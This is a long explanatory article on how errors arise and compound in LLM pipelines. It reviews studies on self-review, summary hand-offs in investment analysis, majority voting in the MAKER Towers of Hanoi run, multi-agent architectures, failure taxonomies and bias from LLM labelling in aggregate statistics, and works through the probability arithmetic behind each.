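Other evidence suggests that shared mistakes matter more than models' preference for their own text. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reexamined experiments in which models chose between their own answer and a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and asked again. On average, 89.6% of the apparent preference remained, so most of it came from the judge's difficulty with the question. Accounting for this did not remove all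 the bias. Gemma 2 9B, for example, still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points on a test of general helpfulness.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models accept corrections when someone else finds the error. They offered models corrections that a program had confirmed, such as adding a required word. Models rejected 15.3% of valid corrections to their own drafts, while models new to the same drafts rejected 20.4%. With 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance, and the study covers only mid-tier models and simple edits. Still, it gives no sign that models resist corrections to their own drafts more than other models do, which fits Tyen and colleagues' view that finding the error is the harder part.

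Where an error appears in the conversation can also affect whether a model corrects it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Fourteen models without special reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to recover from the error when it was in their own reply than when it was in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

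Presenting a model's answer to it as somebody else's takes little effort, but it misses most real errors. Results from tests with planted errors may not carry over to real ones, because planted errors are often ones the model would not have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

### Checking inside a single call

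Reasoning models review their work before they deliver it, so a pipeline built on one already includes some self-review. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this adds in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions to competition and other maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, and used another language model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

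More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of a sensible allocation of effort.

These figures cover only the checking a model does within a call after it has reached an answer, which is also the kind of checking a separate self-review prompt asks for. If a model catches a slip partway through a calculation, before it has an answer, Kang and colleagues count that as part of the first attempt.

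Reflection may be more useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off after the first appearance of an answer or after the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longer solutions made the models about four points more accurate. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

### Letting a gate decide

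If self-review improves some answers and harms others, a pipeline could review only those that review is likely to improve. Zhang tested this with a gate, a small classifier that determines whether the first answer should be revised. It uses signals such as the model's confidence, the answer's length and whether the format is valid. The gate doesn't need the correct answer when it runs, but training it requires questions with known answers.

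Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but using the gate to revise selectively raised it to 86.0%. The gate let through 276 repairs and 106 harmful changes. If Zhang's summaries describe the same run, it must also have blocked at least 448 harmful changes to account for the gap in accuracy between selective revision and revising every answer.

The gate failed for Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause. Revising every answer without a gate raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%.

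Even the 83.7% may not reflect better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all started at exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question, and that this answer is correct about 85% of the time. The review prompt told models to change an answer that the premises did not justify, which could push them towards "no". Qwen3-Coder may therefore have gained much of its 27.6 points by moving towards the more common answer.

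Zhang also had a selector choose one of three policies for each model and task: keep every first answer, revise every answer, or use the gate. The chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings. Zhang calls the gate and selector results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the questions used to tune each policy were separate from those used to test it. If they overlapped, the success on BoolQ is probably overstated and the count of ten failures is probably too low.

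## Chains of steps: a two-step investment pipeline and a million-step puzzle

A model that reviews its own answer can still see the question, but in a chain, the second model often sees only what the first one passed on, so it can't tell what is missing. The competitor brief described at the start went wrong because a summary contained a false figure, but a summary can also mislead the next step when every sentence in it is true.

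### A summary between the filing and the decision

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-step pipeline for investment analysis. One model reduces a company document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. A second model judges what the bullets imply for the share price. The documents were 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to analysts. They covered three quarters of 2025 and came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms.

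The second model gives probabilities for three outcomes over the next quarter: a return below −5% (bear), between −5% and 5% (neutral) or above 5% (bull). Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, an investment newsletter, describes these as sell, hold and buy recommendations, which is fair shorthand, although the prompt tells the model to ignore the share's price and valuation, and a real recommendation would have to consider both. Lee and colleagues averaged three runs for each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. They then compared the decision based on the bullets with the same model's decision from the full document.

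Some decisions would change even without a summary, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. As a control, the decision model read the full document a second time. Klement reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash changed about 11% of its decisions on filings and 9% of those on calls. Lee and colleagues give averages of 7.0% and 5.7% across two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Together, these figures suggest that Haiku changed far fewer of its decisions, about 3% on filings and 2% on calls.

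When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the summaries, 31.5% of decisions on filings and 24.9% of those on calls changed, which is 24.5 and 19.2 percentage points above the control. Lee and colleagues tested four summarising models. Klement lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and puts the share of decisions that changed at between one in four and one in three. With each model, decisions on both kinds of document changed more than twice as often as in the control.

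The excess over the control is only an estimate of the summaries' effect. The control measures how consistent the decision model is when it reads the full text, but the model could be less consistent when a summary leaves the evidence closely balanced. Some of the excess may therefore be extra randomness in the second step, although the summary would still be the cause.

### A changed decision may not be a wrong one

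These rates measure how often a decision differed from the one based on the full text, not how often it was wrong. Lee and colleagues did not compare the decisions with later share prices, and the full-text decision may itself have been wrong. A change from neutral to bull also counts as much as one from bear to bull, so Klement's description of recommendations flipping between buy and sell is too strong.

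Suppose the full-text decisions are right 40% of the time, and summaries change 30 of every 100 decisions to one of the other two labels at random. Of those 30, 12 were right and become wrong. The other 18 were wrong, and 9 of them become right. Accuracy falls by only three points, although 30% of the decisions have changed. If all 30 had been right, accuracy would have fallen by 30 points.

Even so, a firm's view of a company shouldn't depend on which model wrote the summary. Any two of the four summarising models led to different decisions on about a quarter of the documents. Some models also shifted decisions towards bear and others towards bull, and a shift in one direction wouldn't average out over a portfolio.

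### What the summaries left out

To find out why decisions changed, Lee and colleagues split each document into single facts and had a model sort them into headlines, context and boilerplate. Headlines are the main signals, such as a rise in revenue. Context is what a reader needs to interpret a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a one-off sale. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in their summaries. Its share fell less for the calls, which are shorter.

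One example concerns an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, the defence company. GPT-5.4-mini's summary described munitions and Golden Dome, an American missile-defence project, as the main new upside. It omitted a warning about older helicopter and missile programmes, and that nobody could quantify the Golden Dome opportunity until the government had settled the design and budget. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary included both points. Gemini's decision was neutral when it was given the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish when it was given GPT-5.4-mini's.

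Lee and colleagues then took the summaries that had changed a decision and added some of the missing facts. For filings, adding context restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For calls, the figures were 33% and 19–27%. Missing context is therefore a cause, but it accounts for a minority of the changes. With the context restored, 63% of the changed filing decisions stayed changed, and some of the 37% would have reverted with any extra text.

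A longer summary doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues tested summary limits from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 documents. Longer summaries brought the probabilities closer to those from the full text, but decisions still changed at a rate well above the control rate.

### Better instructions and a check against the source

Several other ways of shortening the documents had mixed results:

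| How the document was shortened | Filing decisions changed | Call decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Not shortened, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Plain prompt, one chunk at a time | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Words with little information deleted (LongLLMLingua) | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Summaries from two models merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Prompt that asks for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
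| Two such summaries, one chosen after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The simplest remedy was a better prompt. The plain prompt asks for the 20 most material facts and doesn't mention what the summary is for. The improved one explains that another model will make an investment judgment from the bullets alone, and asks for the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each number. On filings, the improved prompt removed about 10 of the 24.5 excess points. A better first prompt also helped in the concept-writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

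The last row adds a check that uses an external signal, the original document. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write a summary with the improved prompt, and an agent looks for claims on which the two differ. It searches the document at least four times for the relevant passages, then chooses the summary that overstates the evidence less. The agent is not allowed to edit that summary, because in preliminary tests its edits tended to move decisions further from those based on the full text. If it judges wrongly, the worst it can do is choose the worse of the two summaries.

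Choosing between the two summaries at random would have changed about 21.5% of decisions on filings and 23.6% on calls. The audit itself therefore accounts for 2.0 points of the improvement over the plain prompt on filings and 3.7 points on calls. Most of the improvement came from the new wording on filings and from the audit on calls. The whole procedure costs about three cents per filing, compared with two cents for a plain summary.

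About one in five decisions still changes, nearly three times the control rate for filings. The audit can't restore a fact that both summaries omit, because the agent looks only where they disagree.

### A million moves without an error

The investment pipeline goes wrong at a single hand-off. In longer chains, small errors also accumulate, as in the $p^n$ law. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER, a system the company's AI lab built with the University of Texas at Austin to stop this accumulation.

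Its test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so 20 disks take $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Cognizant cites an earlier study by Apple in which reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

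Each call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for choosing the next move. The model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. Prompts don't include the reasoning from earlier calls, so a confused explanation can't mislead later steps.

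MAKER then repeats each call until one reply has three more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly, which is another reason to ask for one move at a time. If a model gets each move right 99.8% of the time, a call that makes 1,000 moves is completely right only 14% of the time, and matching replies become rare.

Finally, MAKER discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and draws a new one. In the developers' tests, about one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. The model had usually made a mistake and repeatedly tried to explain it. If MAKER discards a correct reply, it only needs to call the model again.

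The developers used GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model without special reasoning training. They had first estimated error rates and costs on a sample of moves and found that some small models were about as accurate on this task as more expensive reasoning models. Each move needed at least three votes, so the run took over 3.1 million calls. They estimated that GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

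### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose each vote is independent and there are only two possible replies, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. Voting stops when one reply leads by $k$ votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right reply wins. It contains some number $m$ of wrong votes and $m+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{m+k}(1-p)^m$. Now swap every vote. The new sequence stops at the same point, but the wrong reply wins, with probability $p^m(1-p)^{m+k}$. The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of

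$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

This factor doesn't depend on $m$, so it is the same for every such pair of sequences. It therefore also gives the overall odds that the right reply wins. One of the two replies wins eventually, which turns the odds into a probability:

$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.998$, a somewhat higher error rate than the developers measured for short replies, the formula gives these results for the full puzzle:

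| Lead required ($k$) | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | about $10^{-912}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 500 times rarer, so a chain can be about 500 times as long at the same reliability, and the required lead grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. The first three replies nearly always agree, so the average move needs only 3.01 votes.

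According to the formula, voting has no effect at $p = 0.5$ and lowers accuracy below that, because requiring a larger lead makes the more common wrong reply more likely to win. Voting does better than the formula predicts when wrong replies differ from one another, because they split the wrong votes.

### Errors have to differ between samples

Voting works only if the right reply is the most common one at every move, and a high average $p$ does not guarantee that. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for many agents reaching the same wrong answer by similar reasoning, and lists shared training among the causes. MAKER is exposed to this risk because it draws every vote from the same model with nearly the same prompt.

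*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models the problem as a hidden shared failure, which changes the error rate of every voter at once. Under a similar assumption, rare shared errors can ruin a million-step chain. Suppose the model gives the same wrong reply 60% of the time on one move in 100,000. This raises the average error rate by only 0.0006 percentage points, which a test on 10,000 moves would almost certainly miss. But the full puzzle would contain about ten such moves. If a reply needs a three-vote lead to win, the right reply wins on each of these moves with a probability of 23%, so the chance of getting all ten right is less than one in two million. Requiring a five-vote lead lowers the 23% to 12%.

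The developers looked for repeated errors by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence that errors don't recur, because each run probably contained only 10 to 20 errors. Even if one error in ten tended to recur, two such runs could easily have shown no overlap.

In the full run, with a generous length limit and a program that repaired badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected from independent errors. Discarding long and malformed replies removed much of this excess but barely changed the average error rate, so its main benefit was to make errors less correlated.

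One move still needed 18 votes, which would practically never happen if every move had the same low error rate. In the published wrong replies, the model misread which disk was on top of the third peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates. The right reply eventually won, and asking for the position as well as the move may have helped by splitting the wrong votes.

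A few lines of code would have rejected both replies. MAKER's format check tests whether a position contains each of the 20 disks exactly once, but not whether a larger disk lies on a smaller one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy rather than deterministic checking. A program could check every move in this puzzle with certainty, or solve the puzzle without a language model. The result matters because it shows that voting can keep a very long chain correct, which would be most useful for steps that no program can check.

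### Why a summary is harder to protect

The Towers of Hanoi is almost ideal for voting because the prompt supplies the strategy and the model only has to apply a rule. Cognizant describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and names idea generation and planning as the next step. In a preliminary experiment, the developers also had agents vote on how to divide up a task. This went beyond executing a supplied plan, but the task was multiplication, which still has exactly one right answer. The system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six digits.

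The position of the disks also records everything the next step needs, so a move is right or wrong given that position, whatever happens later. Most practical chains lack this property. *MarkovSim* (2026), for example, describes an agent that builds computer simulations and checks its work after every step. Over 18 runs, it made 134 repairs, of which 117 fixed a fault within the step where it arose. The other 17 were needed to correct eight faults that had passed their own step's check. Both runs that failed involved a fault of this kind. Two of the eight arose because the plan for a step lacked a detail that a later step required. The agent had followed the plan faithfully, so stricter checks within the step would not have found these faults.

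A summary has the same weakness, because whether an omission matters depends on the decision that follows. Summarizing also removes about 96% of the text by design, so the next model can't reconstruct what is missing. Two summaries of a filing almost never match word for word, so voting can't work by counting identical outputs.

Counting votes on the final decision instead can't correct errors in the summary, because every run of the decision model reads the same summary. Lee and colleagues averaged three runs of the decision model for every text, and the changes remained.

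Writing several summaries and voting on the decisions they lead to would be closer to MAKER's method. If each summary independently changed 25% of decisions, requiring a lead of three votes would cut this to about 4%. But the errors aren't independent, because summarising models tend to go wrong on the same documents. If two models each changed 28% of decisions independently, their decisions would agree on at most 60% of documents, whereas the four models agreed on 75% on average. Repeated readings by one model have a similar limit. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that errors in repeated extractions from a fixed document are correlated, so extra readings soon stop adding much information.

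Voting could still help with part of the work. A pipeline could extract revenue, margins and sales forecasts as separate values, because it is easy to check whether two readings of a number match. But someone would have to decide in advance which values matter, and comparing numbers would not cover the non-numerical caveat that changed the decision on Lockheed Martin.

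## Parallel agents whose outputs are merged unchecked

A pipeline can also run several agents at once and merge their outputs. If each agent writes one chapter of a market report, the merged report is right only if every chapter is, so adding agents makes it less reliable. If all the agents answer the same question, the pipeline can take a majority vote. Only most of the agents then have to be right, and adding more usually makes the result more reliable.

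### Joining parts and counting votes

Suppose ten agents each write one part of a report, and each part has a 5% chance of containing an error. The report then has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, as in the ten-step chain, even though no agent depends on another. A reviewer who catches and fixes four in five errors, and introduces none, lowers the chance of an error to 1% for each part and about 10% for the whole report.

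Now suppose five agents answer one yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 94\%$$

The vote works as a check even though nobody reads the answers, just as it did for single moves in the Towers of Hanoi. But if the five agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one agent, and the other four calls are wasted.

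Most real systems probably lie in between. Suppose that in one case out of ten all five agents rely on the same faulty source and get the answer wrong. To be right 80% of the time overall, each agent must be right about 89% of the time in the other cases. The majority is then right in 89% of all cases instead of 94%, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 90%.

Discussion between agents can also create shared errors, because debate can encourage premature agreement, as *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* notes. Sycophancy toward other agents is probably seldom the cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed kinds of failure, and sycophancy is among the rarest.

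### One agent, three isolated agents, or three with a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations of model, benchmark and architecture across six benchmarks.

The "independent" architecture is the closest to a single-pass merge. Three agents work in isolation, and the system concatenates their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised architecture, an orchestrator (a coordinating agent) divides the task among three agents, cross-checks their outputs and can start another round, with a limit of five rounds. The other three architectures are a single agent, three agents that debate each other, and a hybrid that combines an orchestrator with debate.

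The table gives average success rates across models. Some of them are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
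| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The unchecked merge did worse than a single agent on four benchmarks, about the same on Terminal-Bench and much better on Finance Agent. Fortune (2025) reported that on Finance Agent the centralised system did 80% better than a single agent and the independent system did 57% better. These relative gains correspond to 28 and 20 percentage points. So the independent system achieved most of the centralised system's improvement on financial questions, even though nothing compared its agents' answers.

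The questions reward breadth, since a good answer may draw on company filings, news and several calculations. The benchmark grades answers against experts' rubrics, so a concatenated answer can probably earn credit for anything that one of the three agents found.

In PlanCraft, an agent has to carry out one sequence of actions in the right order, and combining three separate attempts doesn't produce a better one. Even with checking, the centralised system solved only half as many problems as a single agent. Kim and colleagues show why with the example of crafting a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the material and crafts the wall in three turns. The centralised system had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that was already visible to everyone, and a third do the crafting, although only the third was needed.

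The Terminal-Bench result is much less certain than the finance one. It rests on only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for a single model and architecture typically extends about 20 points either side. The independent system's one-point lead is too small to show a real difference, and the centralised system's seven-point shortfall could also be partly due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. Switching from a single agent to independent agents lowered GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 35%, but raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 40% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 36%. With 100 tasks, both rises are small enough to be chance. The centralised system beat the single agent with all three models, by 3 to 14 points.

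The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This finding isn't about checking, but it resembles the break-even condition for checks. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain from adding agents, though, as the results on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench show.

### What the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 count

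The study by Kim and colleagues is best known for reporting that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised ones 4.4 times, relative to a single agent. The first figure does not necessarily mean that an unchecked merge delivers a wrong result 17 times as often.

On the four benchmarks in the study's first version, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so no system could have failed more than 1.9 times as often. Calculated from Kim and colleagues' averages, the independent system failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent (63.0% of tasks) and the centralised system 1.01 times as often (53.7%).

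The larger numbers come from an analysis of the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. Kim and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how far errors spread through a run, whether or not the final result is wrong. A run with three agents and several rounds produces more text in which an error can appear, be repeated and perhaps be corrected.

The same paper also measures the rate of factual errors, which is closer to what a user would notice. Architectures in which agents review each other's work, or an orchestrator reviews it, had 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent, while the independent system had 4.6% more. The trace figure of 4.4 for the centralised system therefore can't be read as a count of delivered errors, because that would mean adding agents and a reviewer had more than quadrupled them, when they actually fell.

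The breakdown by error type gives the best evidence that an orchestrator catches errors. The rate of omitting earlier context was 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline, 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with centralised ones. The difference was much smaller for numerical errors that build up over a calculation, where the rate was 23.2% with independent agents and 18.3% with centralised ones. An orchestrator that reads every agent's work can easily notice a missing fact, but it may not repeat the calculations.

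Kim and colleagues also have only one trace figure per architecture, which they apply to every benchmark. They therefore assign independent agents the factor of 17.2 even on Finance Agent, where those agents failed less often than a single agent. Readers can't tell from this figure which tasks make an unchecked merge dangerous.

Amplification also didn't predict success in Kim and colleagues' own regression. In the first version, with 180 configurations, higher amplification appeared to do more damage on tasks with many tools ($p = 0.007$), and Kim and colleagues used this to explain the poor results of independent agents. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), on Google Research's website, presents that version. After the revision added two benchmarks, the coefficient changed sign and was no longer significant ($p = 0.332$). The direct effect of amplification wasn't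 significant either ($p = 0.658$).

Architectures with higher amplification did seem to lose more on tasks that a single agent already handled well ($p = 0.022$, or 0.030 after allowing for the grouping of results by benchmark). This result would not be significant after correcting for testing 19 predictors at once, so it is weak evidence at most.

None of this proves that error propagation is harmless. The regression includes five measures that are constant within each architecture, such as amplification, overhead and the amount of overlapping work. Five architectures allow only four independent comparisons, so the data can't separate the five measures' direct effects.

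The comparison between architectures has a similar problem, because the centralised system differs from the independent one in more than having a check. Its orchestrator also divides the task, directs the agents and gives them further rounds. The centralised system averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for the independent system and 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of reasoning tokens, which rules out token count as an explanation but leaves these other differences. To isolate the effect of the check, they would have to keep the three independent agents exactly as they are and add one reviewer of the merged output, which none of the five architectures does.

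### How many failures come from poor verification

Kim and colleagues use MAST, a catalogue of multi-agent failures from the University of California, Berkeley, to help sort errors. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 do not come from MAST, which is a separate study. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), MAST's annotators read records of seven multi-agent frameworks working on more than 200 tasks and identified fourteen kinds of failure.

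*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown of MAST in which 23.5% of failures are due to verification and termination. Missing or incomplete verification accounts for 8.2% and incorrect verification for 9.1%, or about 17% together. The remaining 6% or so are runs that ended too early. *Beyond the Leaderboard* repeats a different breakdown, with about 42% of failures due to specifications and 37% to misalignment between agents. The remainder is the 21% figure for verification that is still cited.

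These percentages describe where the annotators saw things go wrong, not the share of failures that a good check could prevent. If an agent misunderstands its role early in a run and writes the wrong report, MAST can label the failure as a specification problem, even though a competent reviewer might have caught it at the end.

Bad checks are also common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the label "incorrect verification" to agents built on three newer models:

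| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The paper treats the gap as evidence that verification failures strongly predict task failure. Part of the gap comes from how the label is defined, because an agent can only approve a wrong final answer in a run that fails. The last column is more informative, and shows that half of the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B still contained a faulty check.

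The rates also vary so much between models that a team shouldn't assume MAST's percentages fit its own system. The Berkeley group now recommends building a taxonomy for each system from that system's traces. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), the group accepts a taxonomy only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces that weren't used to create it. MAST remained a strong baseline in the paper's experiments.

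### Which votes to check on a limited budget

If a pipeline counts votes and can check only a few results, the size of the majority might help determine which ones to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* models nine agents that each vote yes or no, and works out exactly when the obvious rule of checking the close votes fails.

Under ordinary conditions, each agent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, so the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If a shared failure, such as a misleading document that every agent reads, occurs in 10% of cases and raises each agent's error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of all cases. About 85% of those errors come from the shared failures.

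How the votes are passed on also affects the error rate. Suppose the nine agents work in three groups, and each group's leader reports only the group's majority. If two groups have two yes votes each and the third has none, the result is yes by two groups to one, although only four of the nine agents voted yes. Without shared failures, grouping the votes this way raises the error rate from 1.96% to 3.02%. Reporting the number of yes votes instead takes one extra bit per group and gives the same result as counting all nine votes together.

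A check in this model replaces the majority's answer with that of a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. How much a check is worth depends on how often the majority is wrong at each split of the vote. These rates follow from the paper's formula for two severities of shared failure:

| Vote | Majority wrong, if a shared failure misleads 80% of agents | Majority wrong, if it misleads 90% |
|---|---|---|
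| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the 80% column, close votes are the best ones to check. Checking all votes of 5–4 and 6–3 uses the verifier in 26% of cases and lowers the final error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%. The same number of checks on randomly chosen cases lowers it only to 9.06%.

If a shared failure misleads each of nine agents with a probability of 90%, a unanimous vote is wrong more often than a 5–4 vote. Without a shared failure, nine agents with a 20% error rate all agree on the right answer 13% of the time, since $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$. With one, they all agree on the wrong answer 39% of the time, since $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. Shared failures are rare, but they produce unanimity about three times as often, so they account for almost a quarter of all unanimous votes.

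In this situation, checking close votes works worse than checking cases at random. Checking 24% of cases lowers the error rate from 11.75% to 9.98% if the pipeline picks close votes, and to 9.41% if it picks at random. The best rule checks unanimous votes first, then 5–4 votes, and uses the few remaining checks on 8–1 votes, which lowers the error rate to 6.73%. If the other numbers stay the same, unanimous votes become better to check than close ones when a shared failure has more than about an 88% chance of misleading each agent.

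This assumes that the shared failure doesn't also mislead the verifier. If the verifier reads the same misleading document and is always wrong in those cases, checking every vote under the milder failure (which misleads 80% of agents) gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. Checking only the 5–4 votes gives the lowest rate of the cutoffs tested, 10.39%. Such a verifier can settle ordinary disagreements, but it will confirm the unanimous mistakes. A team that wants to check unanimous votes should therefore give the verifier a different source from the one the agents used.

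All of these rates are invented, and the model is simple. Votes are binary, so any two wrong agents agree, whereas on an open question they might give different wrong answers. The model also assumes that every check costs the same and that agents still err independently within a shared failure. It shows that the best rule can reverse, but not which rule is best for a real system.

The paper suggests collecting cases with trusted answers at every split of the vote and measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong. A team that reviews only close votes would have no record of its unanimous errors. The paper also recommends tracking which sources the agents used. If nine agents agree but all relied on the same web page, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the page itself.

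## Thousands of unchecked labels combined into one statistic

A merged report or a majority vote combines a handful of outputs, but many pipelines combine thousands. A language model reads each document once and either labels it (whether a complaint is about billing) or extracts a value from it (the number of patients in a trial). A script then turns the results into a percentage, an average or a regression, which estimates how one variable changes with others. Whether a few wrong labels distort the result depends on whether the errors cancel.

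### Why more documents don't help

Suppose a model reads the amounts on 10,000 invoices, and each reading is typically off by $50, too high as often as too low. These errors largely cancel in the average, which is typically off by $50 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 50 cents. But suppose the model also mistakenly adds a refundable $20 deposit to every amount. The average is then about $20 too high, and using a million invoices wouldn't fix that.

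Yes-or-no labels are trickier, because even random slips usually push the total in one direction. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 complaints are about billing, and the model is right on 95% of both kinds. It finds 2,850 of the billing complaints and wrongly flags 350 of the other 7,000, so it reports 3,200, or 32%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.32 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{10{,}000}}$$

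or 31.1% to 32.9%, which excludes the true 30%. The formula allows for chance in which complaints arrived, but not for wrong labels. With a million complaints, the interval would shrink to 31.9% to 32.1%, around the same wrong number.

The total is too high because there are more non-billing complaints than billing complaints to mislabel. If the true share is $\pi$, the measured share is too high by $0.05(1-\pi) - 0.05\pi$, or $0.05(1-2\pi)$. At a true share of 50%, the two kinds of error cancel. At 1%, the measured share is 5.9%, almost six times the true share, and about five in six of the flagged complaints are not about billing.

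In labelling experiments at Caltech, improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of a model's initial mistakes. Mistakes the model had made confidently were especially hard to fix.

### Errors that differ between groups

In many studies, the difference between groups matters more than the percentage in any one group. If 20% of complaints in one region and 40% in another are about billing, the same model's labels give 23% and 41%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 18 but keeps its direction.

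The problem is much worse if the model makes more errors in one group than in another. Suppose the true share is 30% in both regions, with 5,000 complaints each, but the model flags 10% of the complaints it shouldn't in the second region, instead of 5%, because customers there write differently. The measured shares are then 32% and 35.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 for a difference that doesn't exist, even though 93% of the labels are correct. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also warns that a model with 95% accuracy can badly distort a regression if its errors are related to the variables under study.

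Labeling errors can bias a comparison between groups even when they average zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores one group $\delta/2$ too high and an equally large group $\delta/2$ too low. The overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is wrong by $\delta$.

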